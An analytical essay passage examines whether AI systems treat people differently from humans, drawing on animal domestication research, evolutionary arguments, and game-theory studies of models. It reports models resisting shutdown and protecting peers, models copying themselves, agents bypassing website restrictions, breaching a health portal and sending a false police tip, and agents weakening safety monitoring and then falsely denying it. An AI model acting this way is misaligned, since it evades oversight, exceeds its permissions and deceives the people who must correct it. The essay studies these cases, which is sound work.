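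Instrumental reasoning explains part of this behavior. A model that protects itself to finish its task is acting as Omohundro predicted. But the models also prioritized protecting other models over the goals users had given them, and that can't have been a means to those goals. It may have been a means to some other goal, but that explanation would need to identify the goal.

Imitation fits the details better. The models protected even peers they recognized as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more, and they protected themselves more when a peer was present. Similarly, many people will stand up for a difficult colleague, do more for a helpful one, and be braver in company. But human writing contains examples of almost everything, including betrayal, so imitation could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

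The models may instead have protected their peers because developers train them to be considerate and to avoid harm. A model that extends this to other AI systems may treat the deletion of a peer as a harm it should prevent. It would then be applying a good principle more broadly than its developers wanted, without any drive to survive. This explains less about why the models protected themselves.

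Researchers could separate instrumental reasoning from imitation by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the cause is instrumental reasoning | If the cause is imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy will finish the task after shutdown | Resistance should mostly stop | Resistance may continue |
| Developers remove stories about survival and rebellious computers from the training text | Little should change | Resistance should weaken |
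| The system learns from rewards alone and never sees human text | Resistance can still appear | Resistance should not appear |

A system that has never seen human text would provide the clearest evidence, because it has no people to imitate. Turner and colleagues point to work on Atari games in which avoiding virtual death helps an agent even if its only reward is for curiosity, since a dead player sees nothing new. Such an agent can therefore learn to stay alive without having read about death. That makes the instrumental explanation plausible for simple cases, but it doesn't explain why a language model would protect an unhelpful peer. Removing stories from the training text would test language models more directly, but it would be expensive, and an attachment to life probably appears in too much human writing to remove completely.

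How developers should respond to a model that resists shutdown depends on why it resists. If it has work to finish, they can arrange for the work to continue without it, or reward it for stopping when told. If it is playing a character who fears death, they need to train it to play a different character.

Of the possible sources of a drive for survival or power, evolution is the only one for which the difference between humans and AI matters. That difference is reassuring, because a mind that did not evolve has no inherited instinct to survive or dominate. But natural selection also gave people affection for their children and guilt about cheating their friends, and a mind that did not evolve may lack those too. Instrumental reasoning, which treats survival or power as a means to other goals, would be just as much of a worry in an AI that thought exactly as we do. Imitation is a worry because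 of what models have in common with us. Someone can therefore fear that AI will seek survival or power without believing that it is alien.

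## Does the way a mind was selected shape how it treats others?

Dogs and wolves are close relatives, as are bonobos and chimpanzees, but the two species in each pair treat others very differently. Comparing them can show whether disposition can change while intelligence stays much the same. Foxes are the best place to start because researchers selected the animals themselves and kept records.

### Foxes that wag their tails

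In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farms kept for fur. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), he thought tamability, more than any other quality, determined which animals could adapt to life with people. Behaviour depends on hormones and brain chemistry, so he expected breeding for tameness to change those too, and the animals' bodies with them.

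The experiment started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. Researchers bred only the foxes that were friendly to a human experimenter, for instance those that whined or wagged their tails. They chose about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation.

Selection this strict can work fast. Geneticists estimate its effect with the equation *R* = *h*²*S*, where *S* is how far above average the chosen parents are, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *R* is the offspring's gain. Suppose foxes average 2 out of 10 for friendliness, the chosen parents average 5, and *h*² is one third. The parents are 3 points above average, so their cubs should gain about a third of that, raising the average from 2 to 3 in a single year.

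By the sixth generation, a few "elite" foxes sought out human company. Elites made up 2% of the tame population then and about 70% decades later, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. To test whether cubs were learning friendliness from their mothers, the researchers transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive females, and the cubs behaved like their genetic mothers. *Human Social Evolution* reports that the tame foxes also had a less active stress-hormone system, floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts. Many biologists took this as proof that tameness brings with it a set of bodily changes, which they call the domestication syndrome.

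Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding them long before he began. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* includes a 1922 photograph of a farmer on Prince Edward Island holding an apparently tame fox. Elinor Karlsson, one of the critics, says the supposed new traits already existed in the farm population. Trut disputed her argument but accepted that under 10% of the farm foxes had not been very fearful or aggressive. Other biologists, in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but thought the critics had defined the syndrome too narrowly.

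The criticism seriously weakens the story about floppy ears and the idea that Belyaev started with wild animals, but it weakens the result about behaviour much less. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* also infers from the speed of the change that the genetic variation was there at the start. So the breeders took a friendly disposition that a few foxes already had and made it common.

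### Puppies raised by people

In 2021 Hannah Salomons, Brian Hare and colleagues tested whether dogs' friendliness comes from their upbringing rather than their ancestry. They compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, all between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolves had far more human contact. People fed them by hand and slept beside them from soon after birth, while the dogs lived mostly with their mothers and littermates.

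Even so, the dog puppies were 30 times as likely as the wolf puppies to approach a stranger. When a person hid food in one of two bowls and pointed or looked at the right one, 17 of 31 dog puppies chose it more often than chance would explain, but none of the 26 wolf puppies did. The dogs and wolves did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control.

The last result matters most here because it suggests that selection changed how the animals respond to people without making them cleverer in general. The pointing result is harder to interpret, since a puppy wary of people may do badly on any test a person gives.

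Upbringing also makes a difference. In a 2022 study, Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues raised 10 wolves and 12 dogs by hand in the same way from ten days old. At 23 weeks, both the wolves and the dogs showed more affection to a familiar person than to a stranger. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* adds that some dolphins, seals and wolves have learned to use human signals after years of close contact with people. Selection seems to have made it easier for dogs to become attached to people, but wolves can become attached too.

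### Bonobos and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees and bonobos separated between one and two million years ago. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave both a wide range of mental tests, and the two species did about equally well on most. Chimpanzees were better with tools, and bonobos were better at tasks that involved following what others were looking at.

Chimpanzees and bonobos differ much more in behaviour. Male chimpanzees band together to attack neighbouring groups and sometimes kill. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled five decades of records and counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos. The records covered 18 chimpanzee communities and only 4 bonobo communities, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Bonobo groups often mix peacefully when they meet, and females commonly outrank males.

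Hare, Victoria Wobber and Richard Wrangham proposed the self-domestication hypothesis in 2012 to explain the difference. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where no gorillas compete with them for food. Females could therefore travel together and support one another against aggressive males. Those males fathered fewer young, so natural selection acted against aggression, much as Belyaev's breeding did.

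A 2024 field study makes the simple form of this hypothesis harder to believe. Maud Mouginot and colleagues followed 12 male bonobos and 14 male chimpanzees and recorded their chases, charges and bites. The bonobos were aggressive 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, and physically aggressive three times as often. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for bonobos.

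The bonobos differed from the chimpanzees in how they fought. Males mostly fought other males one on one and rarely attacked females. About 13% of chimpanzee aggression involved males acting together, compared with 1% for bonobos. A male who fights alone is much less likely to kill anyone, and one who lives among powerful females has good reason not to attack them.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) criticize the term "self-domestication". In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, they would reserve "domestication" for species that adapt to surroundings people have created, which bonobos have not done.

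The animal evidence supports the limited conclusion that intelligence alone is a poor predictor of conduct, since closely related minds of similar ability can treat others very differently. But it is hard to tell whether the bonobos' conduct comes from their disposition or their social arrangements. If the females stopped supporting one another, the males might behave worse within a generation, long before their genes had changed.

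### Will competition breed selfish AI?

If selection can make a fox friendly or a chimpanzee violent, it matters what is selecting AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies is selecting them, and that it will favour systems that act against us.

Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one that never breaks the law, because the first agent has more options. Even selfish people usually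 cooperate because they need one another, but a sufficiently capable AI might not need people.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, and the mothers then mate again sooner. No lion has to understand this for the habit to spread. Hendrycks also counts an AI that puts people out of work as selfish, even if it does not know what a human is. This definition is so broad that it would also cover the power loom, so showing that AI will become selfish in this sense would not show that it will turn against humans.

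The rest of his argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose companies use two versions of a sales agent, an honest one and one that hides fees. Each month, managers replace every honest agent with two copies of itself and every dishonest one, because it sells more, with three. If the two versions start out equally common, the dishonest share rises from 50% to 60% in the first month. Hendrycks relies on an equation from George Price that gives the change for any trait when the copies are exact:

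Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait (1 for a dishonest agent, 0 for an honest one), *w* is the number of copies, a bar means an average, and Cov is the covariance, which measures whether agents with more of the trait get more copies. In the example, the covariance is 0.25 and the average number of copies is 2.5, which gives the rise of 0.1. If only 1% of the agents hid fees at first, 37% would do so after ten months and 97% after twenty, even though no manager had asked for dishonesty.

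Now suppose inspectors find and delete half of the dishonest agents each month before anyone copies them. The dishonest version then averages one and a half copies, compared with two for the honest version, so it dies out. Catching just over a third of the dishonest agents would be enough to reverse the trend. Whether dishonesty spreads depends on whether the covariance is positive or negative, which the three conditions do not determine.

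### Breeders and strays

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich build their reply on this gap in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have mostly produced meek dogs by not breeding from those that bite. They argue that selfish creatures tend to come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing and reproducing on its own.

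Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators set standards and courts award damages. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed it for killing, as some people breed dogs to fight.

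Hendrycks anticipated part of this. He argues that people often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he sees little point in separating their choices from natural selection. This conclusion is too hasty, because customers and courts can make honesty the competitive choice. But they can only punish the dishonesty they notice. A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually find the cause, while a customer may never learn that an agent hid a fee or encouraged her to depend on it.

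Boudry and Friederich are therefore likely to be right about harms that people can see, trace to a particular system and reject. Hendrycks is likely to be right about harms that help a system sell and that people either never notice or notice only when they can no longer do without the system. For example, the same market could gradually make chatbots less insulting and more flattering.

The scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry reopened the dispute in 2026 with a paper on what they call evolvable AI. They point out that farmers breed cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow outwit a farmer, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it outwit people. Boudry quotes their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. His example shows that a system can become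 more capable without wanting to dominate. It is weaker evidence about agents with internet access, because a more capable agent is harder to stop if it misunderstands its task, whatever it wants.

The three scientists also doubt that anyone controls the breeding. Once a company publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and criminals can copy and modify it, and some will select versions that evade filters. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of villagers who created the old dog breeds, each with different tastes, and says that a criminal who breeds a harmful AI is still a breeder. He is right to blame the criminal, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the victims.

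Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. Developers mostly judge a complex system by its behaviour, so they can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 99% chance of missing it, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand disasters.

Inspection also changes which cheats are common. In the sales example, the best-hidden ones survive, and managers then copy them. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria to multiply unless they kill every one. An inspection that catches half of the cheats this month may therefore catch fewer than half next year.

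Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves in the wild would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They grant that this behavior did not evolve, but say it would make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders.

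An escaped AI system would at first keep the character its developers had trained, as a stray dog may still wag its tail at people. How long that character lasted would depend on how fast the system changed. Dogs take a year or more to produce a new generation, but Hendrycks thinks AI could go through several in minutes.

People can also lose control over how AI is selected without any AI escaping. AI systems already grade other models during training and do a growing share of the research behind their successors. If people only approve the final release, they are still formally in charge, but other AI systems make most of the selection decisions.

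### Is training more like breeding?

A second argument compares evolution to the training of a single model. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans invented condoms. They expect training to go wrong in the same way, by producing minds that pursue something other than what training rewarded.

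One answer, popular on AI safety forums, is that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A developer chooses the texts, tasks and rewards, much as a breeder chooses both the trait and the surroundings in which the animals show it. It makes sense to judge dog breeding by whether dogs behave well around people, as most do, rather than by whether they try to have as many puppies as possible.

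The comparison with dog breeding may understate what training can do. A breeder has to wait for a better puppy to be born and then accept its other traits too, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network towards the behaviour that developers reward. A language model can also write a good description of what people want from a companion, which a dog's genes do not contain.

Breeders start with a wild animal's instincts. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry observes that after thousands of years of domestication, cattle and sheep still fight for their lives at slaughter. A new neural network has no such instincts to remove, though it may acquire something like them from human writing.

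The comparison fails here because a language model may recognize a test, whereas Belyaev's foxes could not work out what the experimenter was scoring and fake friendliness until the breeding season was over. In the run that Google analysed in its Gemini 4 Argon report, pressure on a model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less without making it take fewer. Knowing what people want would help a model deceive them as much as please them.

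Dogs are also a poor guide to what happens when the animal is more powerful than its owner. A dog's devotion is safe partly because the dog has little power to act on it. A superintelligent dog might love people and still decide that the world needed a different sort of person, who would always stay home and play with it.

### A mother and her baby

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports an interview in which Hinton compared present AI to a cute tiger cub, which is fun to watch but which you had better worry about once it grows up. A kind upbringing would not be enough for a tiger, just as it didn't turn the wolf puppies into dogs. Rather than have humans be AI's owners, Hinton proposes giving AI a different nature, with something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. He says a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling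 a more intelligent one.

He has not explained how to build this, but the comparison suggests some requirements. Whatever replaced a mother's hormones would have to make the AI care about our welfare, and not only about the approval of whoever was scoring it. That care would also have to survive further training. A loving mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her child, and an AI that cared about us might likewise try to keep caring. But this would also make it resist correction if its idea of care was wrong.

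An AI would also have to care about the right people. Evolution directed parental care mostly at an animal's own young, and the lions Hendrycks describes kill other males' cubs while sparing their own. An AI devoted to its user, company or country could be dangerous to everyone else.

Not every developer would build such a system, so Hinton also wants research institutes to work on making AI benevolent and on ensuring that the most powerful systems can restrain malevolent ones. Lichtenberg reports Hinton's complaint that hardly anyone is working on beings that care about us. Hinton said that someone who wanted to get rich quickly would build one enormous computer, while someone concerned about humanity's future would try many different approaches. Hinton would also choose the training text more carefully, arguing that nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

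Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who heard Hinton speak in Toronto in 2025, rejects the proposal in Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*. He thinks it rests on the false premise that machines that want to take control are about to arrive. To him, a chatbot's words about what it wants are only a plausible continuation of human writing. He argues that the people who own the chatbots are the ones with designs on us, and that Hinton's solution puts another piece of technology between us and them.

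The objection about wanting has weakened, because agents have since broken out of a test environment and attacked a company, and the damage did not depend on whether they wanted anything in the human sense. Salvaggio's point about owners is harder to answer. He notes that Hinton himself regards persuasion as one of AI's most dangerous powers, and people are easily persuaded by someone who seems to care about them. A company could train an AI to act motherly without caring about people, and use it to sell things.

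Modeling AI on a mother also poses a problem, because a mother makes decisions for her baby. The baby can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't choose where the family lives or what it eats, and she is right not to ask. Children outgrow this arrangement, but under Hinton's proposal people never would, and an AI that loved us might overrule us whenever it thought it knew better.

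## How do AI systems treat people, and how do people treat them?

Researchers can measure how existing AI systems treat people, though nobody has built Hinton's motherly AI. They mostly reuse experiments that psychologists and economists designed for humans, in which subjects divide points, go along with a crowd or decide whether to betray a partner. These experiments test the second step of the two-kinds argument more directly than studies of foxes and bonobos can.

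### Dividing points between strangers

Models that protect one another from deletion might be siding with AI against people. Psychologists look for this sort of loyalty with the minimal-group method, which Henri Tajfel made famous in 1970. An experimenter sorts people into groups on a meaningless basis, then asks each person to divide points between two others. The person knows only which group each recipient belongs to and keeps none of the points. People still tend to favour their own group.

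*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents favor their own group, using 64 agents that all ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. In one version of the task, the first option gave 18 points to one recipient and 6 to the other, the fourth gave 15 and 9, and the seventh gave 12 to each. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was about 6.9, close to an even split. When only the first recipient belonged to the agent's own group, the average was 4.2, close to the split of 15 and 9 in that recipient's favor.

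The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average rose to 6.7, and the bias disappeared. The same thing happened in two other versions, which varied how much favouritism hurt the other group. The agents had discriminated over a made-up division between AIs but not over the real one between AIs and humans, which would surprise anyone who expects AI systems to band together against people.

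However, the agents' instructions described each one as a pupil at a boarding school, with a name, interests and a personality, so they were not exactly acting as AIs. One agent explained a lopsided choice by saying it wanted to support a classmate. Tajfel's first subjects were also schoolboys, so the model may have written what a schoolboy would do.

Other evidence also points to imitation. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 language models to complete sentences beginning with words such as "We are". Nearly all the models with only pretraining favoured "us" and disparaged "them". Only some of the models with further training did so, which suggests that developers can reduce a bias that models pick up from human writing.

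### Fair to people, if they are people

When Wang and colleagues led the agents to doubt that the humans were real, the agents' bias against them returned. The researchers conclude that the model has learned a rule to treat humans fairly, which suppresses its group bias only when it thinks a human is involved. They inferred this from the agents' choices without looking inside the model, but the pattern is clear enough to cause concern.

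An AI agent often can't tell who it is dealing with. A message asking for more time to pay rent might come from a tenant, from software the tenant uses, or from a test the agent's developers set up. If the agent is considerate only when it is sure it is dealing with a human, a tenant who uses software to write the message may lose out. An agent can also affect people who never appear in the conversation. Two AI purchasing agents could, without talking to a person, agree on a delivery date that keeps a warehouse crew working all night.

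People have a similar weakness, since many will write things to a stranger online that they would never say in person. But they rarely doubt that the stranger is real. Developers could train agents to treat anyone who might be human as human. The agents would then treat some software more fairly than necessary, which seems a minor drawback.

### Whose majority do models follow?

Treating people fairly also involves listening to them. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 language models questions with one correct answer, on subjects from science to logic puzzles. Each model also saw the responses of seven other participants, who had all given the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to it.

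| Who agreed on the wrong answer | How often models followed them |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

Models followed participants labelled as AI more often than unlabelled ones. They followed participants labelled as human slightly less often than unlabelled ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The models may also have treated unlabelled participants as human, in which case the human label would have added no information.

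As the last two rows show, telling a model for no reason that it belonged to Group Blue created a gap of about 12 points between blue and green majorities, larger than the gap of under 6 points between AI and human majorities. People showed a stronger group bias in a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues. They went along with an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

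Models differed from people when one participant gave the right answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a single ally cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When a model faced a wrong majority from its own group, a correct answer from an outsider made it *more* likely to follow the majority, raising the rate from 16.7% to 21.4% on average across the different kinds of group. The increase was smallest when the groups were AI and human, but a person who tries to correct a team of AI agents may still fail to persuade them, even when the person is right.

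Most of these effects disappeared when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering. This is encouraging for agents that routinely reason first, but less so for the small, cheap models that companies use for quick decisions.

### A taste for machine prose

Models can also put people at a disadvantage without any indication that people are involved. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

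When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose it for 89% of the products, while people chose it for 36%. The figures were 78% and 61% for papers, and 70% and 58% for films. These gaps suggest that the quality of the descriptions alone doesn't explain the models' preference. But only 13 people took part, about six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough.

Either loyalty to AI or a preference for a style could produce this result. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found that each model hardly favoured its own writing over that of the other four. A model chose its own text about 2 percentage points more often than expected, given the text's popularity and how often the model chose machine writing in general, and that difference could be chance. All five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions. Żatuchin has a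 commercial interest in the question, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) provides stronger evidence against loyalty. The researchers had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 stories from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 ways. They then asked 556 people and 13 models which version of each story better fitted the intended style.

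| What the judges saw | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Labels swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Both people and models preferred writing they thought was by a human, and the models' preference was much stronger. The result held when the researchers labeled the texts simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The models seem to have learned the human prejudice against machine writing.

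So models may favor machine prose when they don't know where it came from, but mark it down when they do. The first preference may come from how models work. Żatuchin cites research by Koki Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Pretraining trains a model to predict text, so this feature of the process may affect how AI treats people. This is fairly good support for the second step of the two-kinds argument, though it involves no ill will.

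A potter loses a sale when an AI system chooses a machine-written advertisement over her human-sounding one. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for AI writing help to be treated equally. Similar preferences may also affect who gets jobs. FeedBagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarizes an experiment in which models consistently preferred résumés they had generated to those written by people or other models. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

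That conflicts with Żatuchin's result, and the wider research is also divided. In one study he cites, which compared answers of equal quality, eight of 20 models favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Models therefore don't consistently prefer their own answers, but an applicant assessed by one of the eight that do would have good reason to complain.

### A self that depends on a label

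A model can favour itself only if it has some idea of what it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports a test in which language models matched pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI models. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time on its public website, but only 53% of the time, about what chance would give, through the interface that software developers use.

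The website gives the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT. The developers' version had no such instructions and readily identified itself as Claude when asked. When Lehr and colleagues told this version that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT 94% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. Models even favoured "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, when told that they were Kingo.

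A person's sense of self builds up over years and doesn't change when someone gives them a new label, whereas one sentence can change which side these models are on. This makes a permanent alliance of AI against humanity less likely, but it also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the sentence. For example, if a hospital tells its agent that the agent and the nurses are one team, the agent might favour the nurses over the patients.

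### The prisoner's dilemma

The clearest tests of cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the points below, with the participant's listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
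| **Participant defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

The participant gets more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (37 points instead of 30) or defects (17 instead of 0). The same is true for the partner. But if both defect, they get 17 each instead of the 30 each they would have got by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes the reasoning, because a partner can punish a betrayal later. In this experiment, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for the rest of the game, someone who always cooperates can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. Someone who always defects can expect 105, from 37 in the first round and an average of four more rounds at 17 each. Cooperating therefore earns more points, provided each player expects the other to cooperate.

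Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven of these games for money at two British universities. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. Without messages, they cooperated in 49% of rounds. When they could chat with the AI before each game, they cooperated in 84%. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. People who chatted before every round with another person cooperated about 8 points less than those who chatted with the AI, but by the last three games the difference could have been due to chance.

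In all versions of the experiment, the AI cooperated in the first round of about 90% of games or more, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. Without chat, about 40% of people played as if they had decided always to defect. With chat, hardly anyone did. The AI behaved much the same with or without chat, so chatting seems to have changed what people expected of it or how they felt about betraying it.

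People also played differently depending on who their partner was. The most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, while the most common against the AI with the same amount of chat was to cooperate no matter what the partner did. Perhaps people trusted the AI more, or had noticed that it gave them nothing to retaliate against. With so few betrayals, the two strategies are hard to tell apart.

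Both main comparisons are flawed because they compare students at different universities. The games with AI and chat took place at Lancaster, while the games without chat and those between two people took place at Birmingham, because Lancaster had run out of volunteers. The students at the two universities are probably similar, and a difference between them is unlikely to explain a jump from 49% to 84%, though it could more easily explain a gap of 8 points. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether a lack of chat harms cooperation with an AI more than cooperation with a person.

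### Twenty-five models and no single way of playing

We can't infer much about AI in general from GPT-5.2's good manners. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against one another and against simple programs. The models performed similarly in games that reward coordination or thinking ahead. For example, they all scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on a measure of coordination that runs from 0 to 1.

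AI models differed widely in how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average when they play just once, so some models are much more cooperative than people and others much less.

Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or ability to reason. Anthropic's four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. But rates also changed between models from the same company. Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. A company that replaced one OpenAI model with its successor could have ended up with a far less cooperative negotiator without intending to.

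The models also differed in the final round. Players knew the games had ten rounds, so nobody could punish a betrayal in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. From the first nine rounds alone, the two models would have seemed similar in character. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for Claude and a means of building a reputation for Gemini, but concedes that Claude may just not take into account that a betrayal in the last round can't be punished.

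On this evidence, knowing that a system is an AI helps predict how competently it plays games, but not how kind it is. Knowing that it is a language model doesn't help predict kindness either, since all 25 systems were language models that had learned from similar text, and they still differed in kindness. This counts heavily against the idea that AI's process leads to one way of treating others. The differences more likely come from how each company trains its models, which Affonso did not examine directly.

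Results also depend on the game. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 belong to the same series, yet one almost never cooperated and the other nearly always started by cooperating. They differ in size, but they also faced different partners, scoring and rules about when the game would end. Affonso's models never played against people, so his figures show how models treat a generic opponent.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

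People often behave badly in games with machines. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games with either a person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human but took advantage of it more often, so distrust doesn't explain why they cooperated less with it. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

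In the trust game, one of the games used in this research, the second player is tempted to exploit the first player's trust. The first player can end the game immediately with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give them both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The second player can't justify taking the 100 by mistrust, because the first player has already taken the risk.

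Researchers had found people exploiting AI mostly in Western countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with 604 people from earlier American experiments. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had expected to find some exploitation in Japan too.

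They don't know the reason. A popular explanation is that Japanese religious traditions allow objects to have souls, but a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea view robots less favourably than Westerners do. The Japanese data also date from the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT, when few participants would have talked to an AI. Still, if people in one rich, high-tech country treat machines as they treat each other and people in another don't, exploiting machines isn't simply human nature.

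If a machine can't suffer, taking 100 points from it harms nobody unless it acts for someone, as most AI agents do. The researchers have in mind a cyclist who meets someone else's self-driving car. If cyclists learn that the car always gives way, they can keep pushing in front of it and make its passengers late for work. The owners may then want a car that gives way less often.

The American results are oddly similar to those from the experiment with Wang's agents. Both the Americans and the agents treated humans more fairly than AIs from another group. They protected whoever counted as human and showed little concern for machines in the other group.

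### What agents did on real websites

Laboratory games have clear rules and small stakes. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes what Claude did on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case that Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic called the effects of Claude's actions minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

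OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of that month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Information Age reported that one of the company's agents had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A few days after the count reached 19, ABC News reported, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done it.

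None of these accounts describes hostility, which would mean harming people when the task gave no reason to, or going out of the way to hurt them. Most of Anthropic's cases look like over-persistence, in which an agent treats a barrier as part of the problem to solve. This is unsurprising, since developers reward models for finishing tasks, and it can happen without any ill will toward the people affected.

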